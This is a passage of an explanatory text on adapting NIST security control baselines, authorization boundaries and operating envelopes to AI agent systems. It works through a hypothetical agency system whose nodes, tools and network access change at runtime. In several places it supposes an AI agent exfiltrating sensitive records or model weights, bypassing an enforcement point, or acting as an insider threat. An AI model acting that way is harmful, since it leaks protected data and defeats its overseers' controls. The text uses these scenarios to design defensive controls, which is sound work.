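# Tailoring security control baselines to AI systems whose compute, tools and exposure to theft change while they run

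## Control baselines, system boundaries and AI systems that change while running

A security control baseline is a predefined set of safeguards that an organization starts from when protecting a class of computer systems. US civilian agencies use baselines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes federal security standards. Before an agency runs a new system, its staff define which components belong to the system (the authorization boundary), choose the low, moderate or high baseline, and adjust it to fit the system (tailoring). A senior official then reviews the remaining risk and decides whether the system may run.

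The procedure suits a payroll database, whose servers and software change little from month to month. It is less clearly suited to a system built around a large AI model. After the official has signed, such a system can gain processors when demand rises, switch tools on for one task and off for the next, and load its model onto more machines, each of which gives a thief another place to copy it from.

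US agencies have written "super intelligence" (SI) for AI since the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the term's scope is unchanged. In October 2026, NIST renamed its project to write security guidance for AI *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but documents it had already issued keep the old wording. This text uses "AI".

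### How a control is built

The safeguards come from a catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Its controls address hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, equipment failures, foreign intelligence services and privacy risks. They fall into twenty families, including access control, configuration management, and audit and accountability. No organization is expected to implement the whole catalog. A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, lists which controls belong to the low, moderate and high baselines. Some controls belong to none. Federal law and policy require agencies to implement a minimum set of controls. Companies and state governments may use them voluntarily, and national security systems follow separate guidance.

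Every control has a code made of two letters for its family and a number. AC-6, for example, is least privilege, the access-control rule that users and programs get only the access their work requires. AU-6 belongs to the audit family. Its statement, the text an organization must satisfy, requires staff to review the system's audit records (the logs of who did what) for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report what they find, and adjust the level of review when credible information points to a change in risk.

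AU-6, the control on log review, has parameters that set how often staff review the logs, what counts as unusual, and who receives the report. Some parameters are assignments, where the organization writes in a value. Others are selections, where it picks from a list that NIST supplies. For example, AC-7, on failed logins, lets the organization choose among responses such as locking the account, delaying the next attempt and alerting an administrator. Much of a control's practical strength depends on these values. An agency that reviews its logs every Friday and one that reviews them every ten minutes have both filled in AU-6 correctly, but an intruder could go unnoticed for much longer at the first.

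A control enhancement strengthens or extends a control, and its number appears in brackets after the control's code. AU-6(1) adds automated tools to the review of logs, and AU-6(6) adds a comparison with physical access records, such as those from badge readers. Organizations adopt an enhancement only together with its control. The baselines grow largely by adding enhancements. AU-6 is in all three baselines, AU-6(1) is in moderate and high, and AU-6(6) is only in high.

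### The seven steps and who carries them out

Choosing controls is one step in a longer process that NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-37, sets out. The framework has seven steps:

1. Prepare: the organization assigns roles, settles how much risk it will tolerate, and fixes the authorization boundary.
2. Categorize: it rates the harm that would follow if the system's information leaked, changed improperly or became unavailable.
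3. Select: it picks a set of controls and tailors them until the expected risk is acceptable.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and describes how each one works in this system.
5. Assess: an assessor checks whether the controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired result.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff keep checking the controls, record changes to the system and its surroundings, and report on its security.

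Three people or groups matter most here. The system owner is responsible for buying, building, running and retiring the system. The owner also maintains the system security plan, which records the boundary, the tailored controls and the reasons for each decision. Later, the owner assembles the package of evidence for the official who will decide whether to authorize the system.

The control assessor tests the controls and reports each deficiency with a judgment of its severity. The authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be.

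The authorizing official is the only person in the organization who can accept the risk of running the system. Under SP 800-37, the official may delegate day-to-day work to a representative, but not the authorization decision or its signature, and in a federal agency the official must be a government employee. The official also decides whether a significant change to the system requires a new authorization. For a system that changes hourly, the meaning of "significant" largely determines how often the official must make that decision.

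### From impact ratings to a baseline

An organization assigns a system its baseline in two steps, each governed by a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). The first step follows NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, which defines three security objectives. Confidentiality is lost when information is disclosed without authorization, integrity when it is modified or destroyed without authorization, and availability when people who need the information or the system cannot use it. For each type of information in the system, the organization estimates how much harm each loss would cause. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Loss of life is a high impact, as is an agency's inability to perform one of its primary functions.

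The organization then takes, for each objective separately, the highest rating that any type of information received. In symbols, if r(t, o) is the rating of information type t for objective o, the system's rating for that objective is

R(o) = max over t of r(t, o).

In the second step, FIPS 200 sets the system's impact level to the maximum of R(confidentiality), R(integrity) and R(availability). That level determines the baseline.

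FIPS 199 illustrates the first step with a system that a contracting office uses for large purchases. The system holds both sensitive information about contracts not yet open for bids and routine administrative records.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract information | moderate | moderate | low |
| Administrative information | low | low | low |
| Whole system (highest in each column) | moderate | moderate | low |

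The highest entry in the bottom row is moderate, so under FIPS 200 this is a moderate-impact system and starts from the moderate baseline. Its low availability rating does not reduce the set of controls at this stage. NIST uses the highest rating because a compromise of one security objective usually affects the others. For example, someone who steals a password, which is a loss of confidentiality, can use it to log in and change records, which is a loss of integrity.

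An agency can raise a rating above the formula's result if it judges that its system is more dangerous than its data. In another FIPS 199 example, a power plant's control system initially rates low for confidentiality, but its managers raise the rating to moderate because they judge that a leak of system-level information would do more damage than the formula implies.

That freedom matters for AI because of a simplification in a footnote to the same standard. NIST acknowledged there that running programs also need protection and could have their own categories, but "in the interest of simplification" the standard assumes that the ratings of the information already give a suitable worst case for the whole system. This is reasonable for a database program, since most of the harm it can do comes through the records it holds. The assumption is weaker for a program that can write and execute code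 or send mail to strangers, because such a program can cause serious harm even when every record in the system is of low sensitivity. The calculation alone will not reveal this risk, but an official who sees it can correct for it, as the power plant's managers did.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions toward a goal. A language model on its own only turns input text into output text. In an agent, the surrounding software carries out any action requested in the model's output and returns the result to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The outside functions an agent can call this way, such as a database query, a code runner or a mail service, are its tools.

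The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Staff can copy them like any other file, and whoever copies them can run the model on other hardware, without the owner's logs and restrictions. Exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of information out of a system, can therefore involve an AI system's weights as well as its records. NIST's project on AI controls lists model weights, training data and configuration settings among the components its guidance is meant to cover.

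An AI system's runtime state at any moment consists of its number of processors, its enabled tools, its degree of network access and the number of copies of its weights.

The method describes a system before it runs, but this system changes afterwards. The plan and the assessment describe its configuration on a particular date, and the official relies on both when signing. When Radack (2004) explained the new standard to agencies in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, the government-wide rule was already that they authorize a system before it operates and "periodically thereafter".

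NIST (2016) presents the framework as applicable to any type of system or technology, and the framework allows for change. Monitoring is one of its seven steps, and SP 800-37 encourages automation so that officials can manage risk in near real time. Under SP 800-37, a change in risk or in what a system does may also send an organization back to an earlier step. But going back involves a lot of work. According to NIST, staff must assess the current state of the system, review the work already done, propose a step at which to re-enter, analyze the gaps, document their decisions, notify the people affected and obtain approval from the authorizing official or another relevant decision maker. That is a sensible amount of care for a new version of a payroll program, but software that adds processors on demand can finish its work before staff begin the review.

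Agencies also run ordinary cloud services that add and drop servers by the minute, where a tenth web server identical to the other nine mostly adds capacity. In an AI system, an extra server may hold all or part of the weights, and an extra tool gives the agent a new kind of action. Changes can also be riskier together than separately. An agent that can query a database of sensitive records cannot leak them if it has no way to reach the outside, and an agent that can send mail has little to leak if it sees no sensitive records. An agent with both tools and an open network can send the records out, although each of the three changes might have looked harmless to the person who reviewed it.

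### A hypothetical agency system

An invented example illustrates these problems, and its numbers stay the same from here on. A US government agency runs an AI agent on an open-weight model, meaning a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The agency has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on its own records. Unlike the published weights, the fine-tuned weights are sensitive because they may have retained some information from those records.

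The model has one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so a full copy takes up one terabyte (TB). Engineers also call the weights parameters, but these are unrelated to the parameters of a security control.

| Feature | What can change during operation |
|---|---|
| Processor nodes (servers that run the model) | from 4 to 20 |
| Tools | 12, each on or off |
| Network | closed, or open to an allowlist of approved addresses |
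| Sub-agents | the agent can start others and give them parts of its task |

The system begins at the moderate baseline, which means the agency has judged that at least one kind of failure would do serious harm and that none would do severe or catastrophic harm.

Even this modest design has a great many runtime states. There are 17 possible node counts from 4 to 20, 2¹² = 4,096 ways of setting twelve switches, and two network modes:

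17 × 4,096 × 2 = 139,264.

The total of 139,264 possible states leaves out the sub-agents and the number of copies of the weights. Assessing each state for one minute would take about 97 days of continuous work, but most of the states differ in ways that don't affect security. Running eleven nodes instead of ten, with the same tools and a closed network, hardly makes a new system. Someone has to decide which differences matter before the system reaches them. A security plan that describes the agency's system as it stood on the day of the assessment, say with four nodes, three tools and a closed network, accurately describes only one of the possible states.

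## Drawing the authorization boundary when components come and go

Someone has to decide whether the authorization boundary for the agency's AI agent includes a processor node that runs for an hour, a mail service that another department operates, or a sub-agent that exists for one task.

### The rules for setting a boundary

SP 800-37 Revision 2, the current version of NIST's framework, makes the authorizing official primarily responsible for setting the authorization boundary. The boundary includes people and processes as well as technology, and it determines what the official is accountable for.

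The main test is whether components come under the same direct management, as those inside one boundary generally do. Direct management means budgetary, programmatic or operational authority over the components, together with accountability for them. NIST suggests that components may also belong together if they support the same mission or business function, have similar security requirements, handle similar types of information, or share an operating environment or, in a distributed system, sit in similar ones. NIST offers these considerations as aids, and organizations may draw the boundary elsewhere.

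Including too many components in a boundary makes risk management needlessly complex, while including too few leaves the organization with more systems to manage separately, at a higher total cost. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the system will still depend on some outside systems for services such as login checks, networking or monitoring. NIST calls these "enabling systems", and their own officials are responsible for them.

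Under these tests, if the agency manages all its processor nodes, each node belongs inside the authorization boundary whether it runs for an hour or a year, because it does the same work as the others. Sub-agents also belong inside because they share the main agent's function. A mail service managed by another department belongs outside, as do the machines at the addresses on the allowlist. The tests determine which kinds of components belong inside, but not how many nodes may run at once or which tools may be on together.

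An organization can also divide a system into subsystems and rate each one separately, so that the strictest controls apply only where they are needed. The agency could put the servers that store its fine-tuned weights in their own subsystem. The whole system still takes the highest rating of any subsystem. NIST warns that if staff protect each network segment only according to its own rating, an attacker may get into a weakly protected segment and move on to the rest.

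### What became of "dynamic subsystems"

NIST once had a rule for components that are present only part of the time, in its *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems*, the 2010 revision of SP 800-37. NIST called these components "dynamic subsystems" and associated them with cloud computing and with software that draws on services across a network.

At the design stage, staff recorded the constraints and assumptions for each dynamic subsystem, such as its functions and the systems it would connect to, and put them in the security plan with the appropriate controls. During operation, a person or a program checked whether an arriving subsystem conformed, before or as it connected. A conforming subsystem could join or leave "without requiring reassessments of the entire system". The outer boundary generally stayed the same while the subsystems inside it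 changed.

That comes close to what the agency needs for nodes 5 to 20. Its engineers could specify what software a node must run, what it may store and what it may connect to. A program would then check each new node against the specification and admit it if it complied.

NIST published Revision 2 in December 2018 to replace the 2010 text, which it withdrew on December 20, 2019. Revision 2's section and appendix on boundaries keep much of the neighboring material, including a warning that outside services may change rapidly, but omit the passage on dynamic subsystems. The appendix still has "the effects of changing technologies" in its title, but its diagram of a complex system shows three numbered subsystems and none of the dynamic ones in the 2010 diagram.

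The boundary rules do not forbid the old procedure, and Revision 2 gives organizations plenty of latitude. But the boundary guidance no longer has an explicit rule that an official can cite for letting components join without a reassessment, so the security plan has to include the justification.

### How the Defense Department and FedRAMP draw the line

The US Defense Department's AI tailoring guide of July 14, 2025 divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the hardware or cloud service that runs the model (DoD, 2025, section 4.1). The infrastructure layer needs an authorization, and the authorization boundary is drawn around it. The model needs no authorization of its own. Staff assess its security under a procedure called Assess Only and add the results to the infrastructure's authorization package.

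If the AI system interacts with a system outside the boundary, the two need an interconnection security agreement that describes the interaction and each side's authority. One reason, according to DoD, is that the organization's defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an attack.

This division works well when a model moves to a new node, because the model counts as part of whatever infrastructure hosts it. It helps less with tools, because Section 4.1 has no rule for an agent that gains a tool after the official has signed. A tool that someone else runs is an external system, so people have to negotiate an agreement before the agent can use it. DoD also acknowledges that there is not yet a single set of criteria for how much security evidence about a model is enough. The guide is advice on how to apply existing policy, and its recommendations on individual controls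 belong with the other AI guidance.

FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for agencies, bases the boundary on data. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a cloud provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In FedRAMP's definitions (2026), "handle" covers any action taken with information, from viewing it to disposing of it. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context.

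This test applies regardless of who owns the resource. When an outside service meets the test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the service, why it needs the service, and how it limits the potential harm to the data. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has also listed these outside resources on each product's page in its public marketplace, with the certified ones separate from the rest.

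The test replaces an older approach that relied on a boundary diagram. FedRAMP released it for public comment in 2025 as a simpler alternative, in *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*. It has applied since July 4, 2026 to new certifications under 20x, the program's newer route, which relies mainly on measured outcomes. New certifications under the older route, which relies mainly on documented plans, must follow it from January 1, 2027. Providers that already hold a certification have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply.

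These rules bind cloud providers, so they do not set the boundary of the agency's own system, but they would matter if the agency rented its nodes. FedRAMP counts anything an agency uploads to a cloud service as customer data, which would include the fine-tuned weights. Every resource likely to handle those weights would then fall within the provider's assessment. The agency could also apply the same test to its own system by checking what each of its 12 tools could do to the records and the weights, regardless of who runs the tool.

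### Controls for connections across and inside the boundary

Once staff have drawn the authorization boundary, CA-3 (information exchange) covers the traffic that crosses it to other systems. Staff approve each exchange under an agreement that records the interface, the security requirements, each side's responsibilities and the impact level of the information. They review the agreement at an interval the organization chooses. The terms don't always need a separate document. According to NIST's comment on the control, reproduced on the website Open Security Architecture, staff can put these terms in the systems' security plans when two systems in one organization have different authorizing officials. With an outside company, the terms can go into the contract.

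Under SA-9 (external services), the organization requires the provider to meet its security requirements and use specified controls, documents who oversees the service, and monitors whether the provider complies. A commercial mail service would fall under SA-9 for the provider's duties and under CA-3 for the messages that pass between its system and the organization's.

Monitoring may not achieve much, though. NIST concedes that when an organization has little control over an outside provider, or the service changes rapidly, it may be unable to verify the service by the usual means, such as testing before deployment. The organization can then add compensating controls (substitutes meant to give comparable protection), accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider, or do without the service.

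Inside the boundary, CA-9 (internal connections) requires the organization to authorize connections between components, document each one, end them under conditions it has set, and review whether it still needs them. FedRAMP's version requires that review at least once a year, according to Cloudaware's *CA-9 Internal System Connections (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the control.

CA-9 lets an organization authorize a whole class of components at once, which is useful for a system that grows and shrinks. NIST's examples are printers with a specified processing capability and smartphones with a specific configuration. An enhancement, CA-9(1), adds a compliance check, including of configuration, before a component connects. With both in place, staff describe the class in advance and each new member has to pass a check before it connects, which restores most of the 2010 procedure for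 dynamic subsystems. The moderate baseline includes CA-9 but not CA-9(1), so the agency would have to add the enhancement.

A class authorization does not limit how many components of that class can be added. This matters little for printers, but each extra node may hold another copy of the model weights, so the agency still needs a separate limit on the number of nodes.

A program can admit a node under CA-9 in seconds, but CA-3 and SA-9 depend on agreements between people, which can take weeks. The agency therefore has to settle the terms for every outside tool before adding it to the list of 12. The agent can then switch between the listed tools without delay, but it cannot add a thirteenth on its own.

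### Three possible boundaries for the agency's system

The widest boundary would include everything the agent could reach, meaning every tool, the systems behind the tools and all the addresses on the allowlist. Nothing the agent can affect would be overlooked. But the authorizing official would be answerable for systems that other people manage, contrary to NIST's main test, and a single high-impact system among them would raise the whole to high impact. This approach typically fails because the security plan fills with components that the agency can neither inspect nor repair. The assessor's report then lists controls that nobody could test and deficiencies that stay open because the people who could fix them work outside the agency. The inventory also goes out of date whenever an outside owner changes something without telling the agency. Although it makes a poor boundary, mapping everything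 within reach is still a worthwhile part of a risk assessment.

**A separate authorization for each configuration.** Here each authorization would describe exactly one arrangement of the system. The cost is the number of arrangements. Twelve on-off tools and two network modes give

2¹² × 2 = 8,192

configurations, before anyone counts nodes. At one authorization per working day, and 250 working days a year, the official would need almost 33 years. Treating each of the 17 node counts as a separate configuration brings the total to the 139,264 states counted earlier and the time to about 557 years. The agency could sign off a handful of configurations instead, and that is a reasonable choice for a system that seldom switches. If a job then needs a combination that nobody has authorized, either the work stops or staff run the combination anyway. In the second case, the logs will show hours of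 operation that match no signed authorization.

The agent's memory can cause a less visible failure. Suppose the official has authorized one configuration with the records database on and the network closed, and another with the database off, the mail tool on and the network open. Each is safe if the agent starts with an empty memory. But an agent that reads records in the first configuration and keeps them in memory when it moves to the second can mail them out. Every log entry would match a valid authorization, and only someone who followed a single task through both configurations would notice the leak.

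In a fixed-core design, the boundary surrounds the parts that are always present: the four permanent nodes, the store of model weights, the software that runs the agent, the logs, and an enforcement point. The enforcement point is outside the model and allows or blocks each action the agent requests. Extra nodes join as members of an authorized class and are inside the boundary while they run. Tools that other organizations operate stay outside, and the agent can reach them only through the enforcement point.

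An enforcement point mostly requires engineering work. Someone has to build it, route every request through it and write rules for each tool. It also adds some delay, and if it fails, the agent has to stop or run unsupervised.

The typical failure is a path that bypasses the enforcement point. For example, a code runner might be able to open its own network connection, or an engineer might leave a password where the agent can read it. Staff can look for such paths by comparing network traffic with the enforcement point's log, because a connection without a matching decision in the log must have taken another route. Exceptions cause a slower failure. Someone adds an address to the allowlist for one job and never removes it, and after a year the list is far longer than the one the official saw.

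The fixed core suits the agency's system best if its engineers can show that nothing can bypass the enforcement point. It limits the official's responsibility to things the agency manages, and the official does not have to sign again each time the agent changes tools. The controls on tools cover how an enforcement point reaches its decisions.

### The operating envelope

A fixed core defines what belongs to the system, but the plan must also specify the conditions under which the system may run. It can do so with an operating envelope, the set of runtime states in which the official authorizes the system to operate. A few rules can determine whether a given state is in the envelope, so the plan doesn't have to list every state.

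Suppose that one of the 12 tools, d, queries the agency's sensitive records, and that the official wants the network closed whenever this tool is on. If n is the number of nodes, T the set of enabled tools and w the network mode, the envelope is

E = {(n, T, w) : 4 ≤ n ≤ 20, and w = closed whenever d is in T}.

The rule excludes every state in which the database tool is on and the network is open. With that tool fixed as on, the other 11 can be set in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, so the number of excluded states is

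2,048 × 17 = 34,816.

That leaves 139,264 − 34,816 = 104,448 states inside the envelope. The official has decided on all 139,264 states by approving a one-sentence rule. The enforcement point can apply the rule by checking the node count, one tool and the network mode. A full envelope would also limit the number of copies of the weights.

The assessor cannot test all 104,448 states in the envelope, but can test its edges by requesting a twenty-first node or trying to open the network while the database tool is on. A sample of states well inside the envelope is also worth testing, because the rules exclude only the dangerous combinations that somebody thought of. NIST cautioned in 2010 that knowing the security properties of each subsystem does not necessarily give complete knowledge of the security properties of the whole system.

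This envelope does not solve the problem of the agent's memory. Both configurations in the mail example lie inside it, since the database tool is off by the time the network opens. A rule about states cannot catch a leak that depends on the order of the states, so the plan also needs rules about moves between states. One such rule could require that, before the network opens, the software erase the agent's working files and everything the agent has read during the task.

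NIST accepts in a footnote to SP 800-53B that a control may apply only under certain conditions and that parameter values may change with circumstances. Different parts of the envelope can therefore have different controls, as long as the tailoring decisions justify them.

### The objection that nobody can specify an agent's boundary in advance

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), of a Huawei research center in Germany, argue that the boundary for AI agents cannot be specified at design time. They use "authorization" to mean access control, or deciding whether a person or program may perform an action on a resource. Their argument is still relevant to an official's authorization of a system, because that also depends on knowing what the system is.

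They observe that an agent can run tools, discover other agents and begin working with them during operation, so the set of components takes shape only as the agent runs. They infer that nobody can fix the system's boundary beforehand, and that methods which assume a predefined set of states are impractical. In one of their examples, an agent reads a design document and later hands the job of submitting code to another agent. The documents and the code repository have separate permission systems, and a different agent takes over partway through.

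The argument succeeds against a security plan that consists of a list of components. The agency knows its 12 tools in advance, but not which sub-agents will exist next week or what they will be doing. Even the figure of 139,264 understates the variety, because it counts settings rather than behavior. "Code runner on" counts as one setting, but it lets the agent run any program it might write.

The further inference that the boundary cannot be specified is weaker. An official can limit the number of nodes and restrict the tools and network addresses without predicting which combination will occur at a given time. Since nobody can list every action an agent might take, Ibrahim and Li themselves recommend limiting the resources it can touch, and they describe these limits as "envelopes". An agent that delegates work to another must pass on a narrower scope than its own, and the delegation can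 carry conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds. The paper's argument counts against fixed lists but not against operating envelopes, which people can write before the agent runs.

However, the reply holds only as far as the limits do. The agency can rely on an envelope because its network is either closed or open only to an allowlist. If the agent could contact any address on the internet and recruit whatever agents it found there, the official could still cap the nodes and tools, but would have little idea what the system might become part of. Even when an address is approved, the enforcement point can record what the agent sends to the outside service, but not what the service does with it or whether its operator added an AI agent of its own last week. An envelope can also use only quantities that the enforcement point can measure. Nodes are easy to count, but a sensitive record that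 the agent has paraphrased in an email is much harder to recognize.

The reply does not refute Ibrahim and Li's further conclusion that preventing all misuse is impractical because the boundaries of agent systems keep changing. They want an accurate record of every event relevant to permissions, for use during operation and in later investigations. For the agency, this means logging which sub-agent made each request and which permissions it had inherited, even when the envelope allowed the request.

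## Tailoring the baseline: what the rules allow and where they assume stability

The operating envelope defines the states in which the agency's system may run, but the official also has to know which controls protect the system in those states. To select them, the agency's staff tailor the moderate baseline by removing, adding, replacing or specifying controls.

NIST lets organizations weigh cost, schedule and performance along with risk when they tailor a baseline, and they may tailor once for a whole line of business or separately for each system. They may not remove controls arbitrarily, or remove any that a law, regulation or policy requires. The system security plan must account for every control in the baseline, and the responsible officials approve any removal along with the rest of the plan. Tailoring is itself a control, PL-11, in all three baselines.

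### The six tailoring activities

SP 800-53B describes six activities, starting with common controls. A common control is one that somebody else runs and several systems rely on, such as the guards and locks of a data center. A system that inherits the control does not have to implement it again. The provider supplies assessment results, and the system owner and authorizing official must judge whether the protection is sufficient for that system. In the catalog, NIST warns that a common control can become a single point of failure.

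The agency decides to inherit PE-3 (physical access control) from its data center. The inherited control covers only nodes in that building, so the plan also prohibits the software from starting nodes 5 to 20 anywhere else. Without that restriction, the software could respond to high demand by putting a copy of the weights in a building whose physical access controls nobody on the project had checked.

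Scoping means deciding which baseline controls are relevant to a system. A control on wireless access, for example, applies only if the system uses wireless. Staff may consider where in the system a control applies, the operating environment, the technology, the mission, the security objective the control serves, and law or policy. The baseline follows the system's highest rating across confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a system is rated moderate only because of confidentiality or integrity, staff can weaken or drop controls that serve only availability. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not reduce the protection of security-relevant information.

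Suppose the agency rated availability low because its staff can do the agent's work by hand for a few days. CP-7, which requires an alternate processing site, is in the moderate baseline but not the low one. NIST lists it among the controls that support only availability, so the agency drops it. Dropping it also helps confidentiality, because a site ready to take over would need its own copy of the fine-tuned weights.

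The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets the rules for military and intelligence systems, has less need of this step. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps a system's three ratings separate and uses each one to select part of the controls.

When staff cannot implement a relevant control as written, they may use a compensating control. NIST requires them to explain why they could not implement the original and how the substitute meets the same requirement. They should take the substitute from the catalog if it has a suitable one, and they must assess and accept the risk of using it. CNSS does not allow staff to remove a control because they lack resources. The control still applies, and they must document the gap for the official.

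The agency has this difficulty with CM-7(5), a moderate-baseline enhancement that lets only approved programs run. The agent's code runner executes programs the agent has just written, so nobody can approve them beforehand. Staff could put the code runner on the approved list, but that would in effect approve whatever the agent writes. The agency instead adopts CM-7(6), under which software runs in a confined environment with limited privileges, so a harmful program could still run but could not reach much.

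Staff also fill in the parameters. If no law or policy prescribes a value, the organization chooses one that suits its mission and risk. The assessor judges the control against the completed statement. In its first draft, the agency requires log review (AU-6) every 24 hours and records as its reason that the agent can do little harm outside the system while the network is closed.

Next, staff supplement the baseline with controls it lacks, using a risk assessment to show that the baseline is not enough. *The Model Made Me Do It!* (Lubell, 2021) describes a good precedent from factories and power plants. NIST's overlay for industrial control systems adds AU-4(1), which moves audit records to another system at regular intervals, to all three baselines. NIST had left this enhancement out because most IT systems store their logs locally, but older industrial equipment typically has no room for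 them.

The agency also adds AU-4(1), because logs on a node's own disk may be lost when the node shuts down after an hour. It has every node send its records to the permanent log store once a minute, so at most about a minute of records is lost when a node disappears.

The last activity is to add detail where a control is too abstract to build. Staff may narrow a control's scope or apply it differently in different parts of the system, but NIST cautions them not to change its intent or original wording. The agency's plan adds detail to AC-4, which requires the system to enforce approved rules about where information may flow, by specifying that the enforcement point must do the blocking. Otherwise an engineer could write "never email sensitive records" into the model's instructions and report AC-4 as complete, although nothing would stop the email if the model didn't follow the instruction.

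### The assumptions behind the baselines

NIST built the baselines on five working assumptions about a typical system. CNSS adopts all five for its own baselines but concedes that few systems match them completely.

NIST assumes that information is relatively persistent, meaning that it stays useful for days or weeks. The agency's records and fine-tuned weights fit this assumption, but much of what the agent handles as it works does not, since a sub-agent's notes may last ten minutes and a node's disk an hour. According to NIST, some baseline controls may not apply when an assumption fails. In this system, short-lived working files may need less backup, but short-lived logs need more protection, so the agency added AU-4(1).

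Two more assumptions are that a system has several users and that some of its information is off limits to some of them. Both hold for the agency, where several employees give the agent tasks and some of them are not allowed to read every record. But the fine-tuned model could repeat parts of the records it was trained on to any employee who asked the right question, even if the database would deny that employee access. The agency could limit use of the agent to employees with access to all the training records, or leave the most sensitive records out of the training.

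NIST also assumes that systems are networked and general-purpose. An agent that writes its own programs is certainly general-purpose, but the agency's system is networked only some of the time. When its network is closed, the system is closer to the isolated systems that NIST mentions among the grounds for tailoring. This makes the method awkward to apply, because staff are meant to check the assumption once, and whether it holds can change within hours.

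Finally, NIST assumes that the organization has the structure, resources and infrastructure to implement the controls, and says that federal agencies generally do. That assumption seems safe for guards, training and log storage. Enforcement points for AI agents are less familiar, and an agency may have to hire people who can build them.

There are also five conditions that NIST did not design the baselines to address:

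| Condition | Does it apply to the agency's system? |
|---|---|
| Insider threats | Yes, from employees and arguably from the agent itself |
| Advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who stay in a network for a long time) | The agency should assume so, since both its records and its weights are worth stealing |
| Classified information | No |
| Information that needs special protection under a law or policy | Probably, given the sensitive records |
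| Communication with systems in other security domains, meaning under different security rules | Only if an address on the allowlist belongs to such a system |

Where a condition applies, staff will probably need to add controls. The baselines address insider threats a little, since all three include AT-2(2), which requires training employees to recognize them. But none includes AT-2(5), the equivalent training on advanced persistent threats, or IR-4(6), which covers handling incidents that insiders cause.

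CNSS baselines assume a more hostile environment, in which insider threats exist and advanced persistent threats may already be inside the systems. Even so, CNSS describes the resulting protection as minimal. Its rules do not bind the agency, but the controls it added to NIST's baselines are useful candidates for the agency to consider when supplementing its own.

### Whether a control may depend on the runtime state

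Under conditional tailoring, staff set a rule in advance that makes a control or its parameter depend on the runtime state. The main authority for this is footnote 27 of SP 800-53B, which also allows different controls in different parts of the envelope. There NIST lets staff base tailoring decisions on timing and accepts that parameter values "may change under certain circumstances." The catalog offers another route, which NIST calls iteration. An organization may use one control several times with different values, "perhaps being applied in different situations."

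But four pages after the footnote, NIST states that a value, once specified, becomes "a permanent part of the control." Its example of iteration is an organization with several systems, each with its own values, not one system whose values alternate.

The scoping rules help only with individual nodes. NIST's grounds for tailoring include the use of virtualization to create non-persistent copies of operating systems and applications. The agency running the system can therefore argue that staff should patch the master image from which nodes start, and need not patch a node that will be gone in an hour. This argument relies on the nodes always being short-lived. The scoping rules do not cover what should happen when the number of nodes grows from four to twenty.

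The footnote and the "permanent part" sentence conflict only if a parameter value must be a single number. The blank in AU-6 could read "every 24 hours while the network is closed and every 15 minutes while it is open." That text is as permanent as a number, even though the interval it sets varies, and an assessor can test the completed statement. If permanence ruled this out, it would be hard to see what the footnote's remark about parameter values means.

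Some controls are designed to adapt to changing conditions. AU-6 requires staff to adjust the level of audit record review when the risk changes. Under AC-4(3), an organization can allow or block information flows "based on changing conditions," according to NIST's commentary, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(3) Dynamic Information Flow Control*. Overlays can also set parameter values for very specific situations under NIST's rules.

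An official could reasonably object that footnote 27 is thin support for a program that changes security settings at night with nobody watching. The footnote does not settle who decides that circumstances have changed or mention automatic switching. It also reminds agencies that the White House's Office of Management and Budget may prohibit tailoring particular controls. CNSS warns against treating decisions about controls as "unchangeable for the entire system life cycle," but it is referring to people revising a plan as a system's use changes.

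On balance, NIST's rules permit conditional tailoring if staff write the whole rule into the plan before the system runs, justify every value in it, and get the official's approval. By approving the rule, the official makes the decision, and the software only applies it. Letting the agent or another program choose a value during operation would not qualify, because the assessor would have no completed statement to test and nobody would have justified the value.

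### One conditional rule in the security plan

The agency's staff could replace the 24-hour value in their first draft with the following entry. The intervals are illustrative.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Control and parameter | AU-6, how often staff review the audit records |
| State that it depends on | Network mode, as the enforcement point measures it; the agent's own report does not count |
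| Network closed | Review at least every 24 hours |
| Network open | Review at least every 15 minutes |
| State unknown | If the latest reading is more than one minute old, the 15-minute value applies |
| Changeover | Staff complete a review before the network opens, and another after it closes to cover the last minutes |
| Justification | The agent cannot send records out while the network is closed, so late discovery of misuse does less harm |
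| Evidence | The log records each reading and each change of value, with the time |

If w is the network mode and a is the age of the latest reading in minutes, the longest permitted interval between reviews is

f(w, a) = 24 hours if w = closed and a ≤ 1, and 15 minutes otherwise.

The word "otherwise" puts every case that nobody foresaw, such as a failed sensor or a network that is only half closed, under the stricter value.

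The changeover entry is easy to forget. Without it, the network could open with almost 24 hours of activity still unreviewed, and an agent that had improperly gathered records that morning could send them out before anyone looked at the log.

Staff can also keep the tailored baseline in a machine-readable format. Lubell describes NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), in which a file called a profile records the selected controls, their parameter values and any additions. The agency could keep one profile for each network mode and compare the two automatically, so that a reviewer sees only the differences.

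### Controls made for change that no baseline includes

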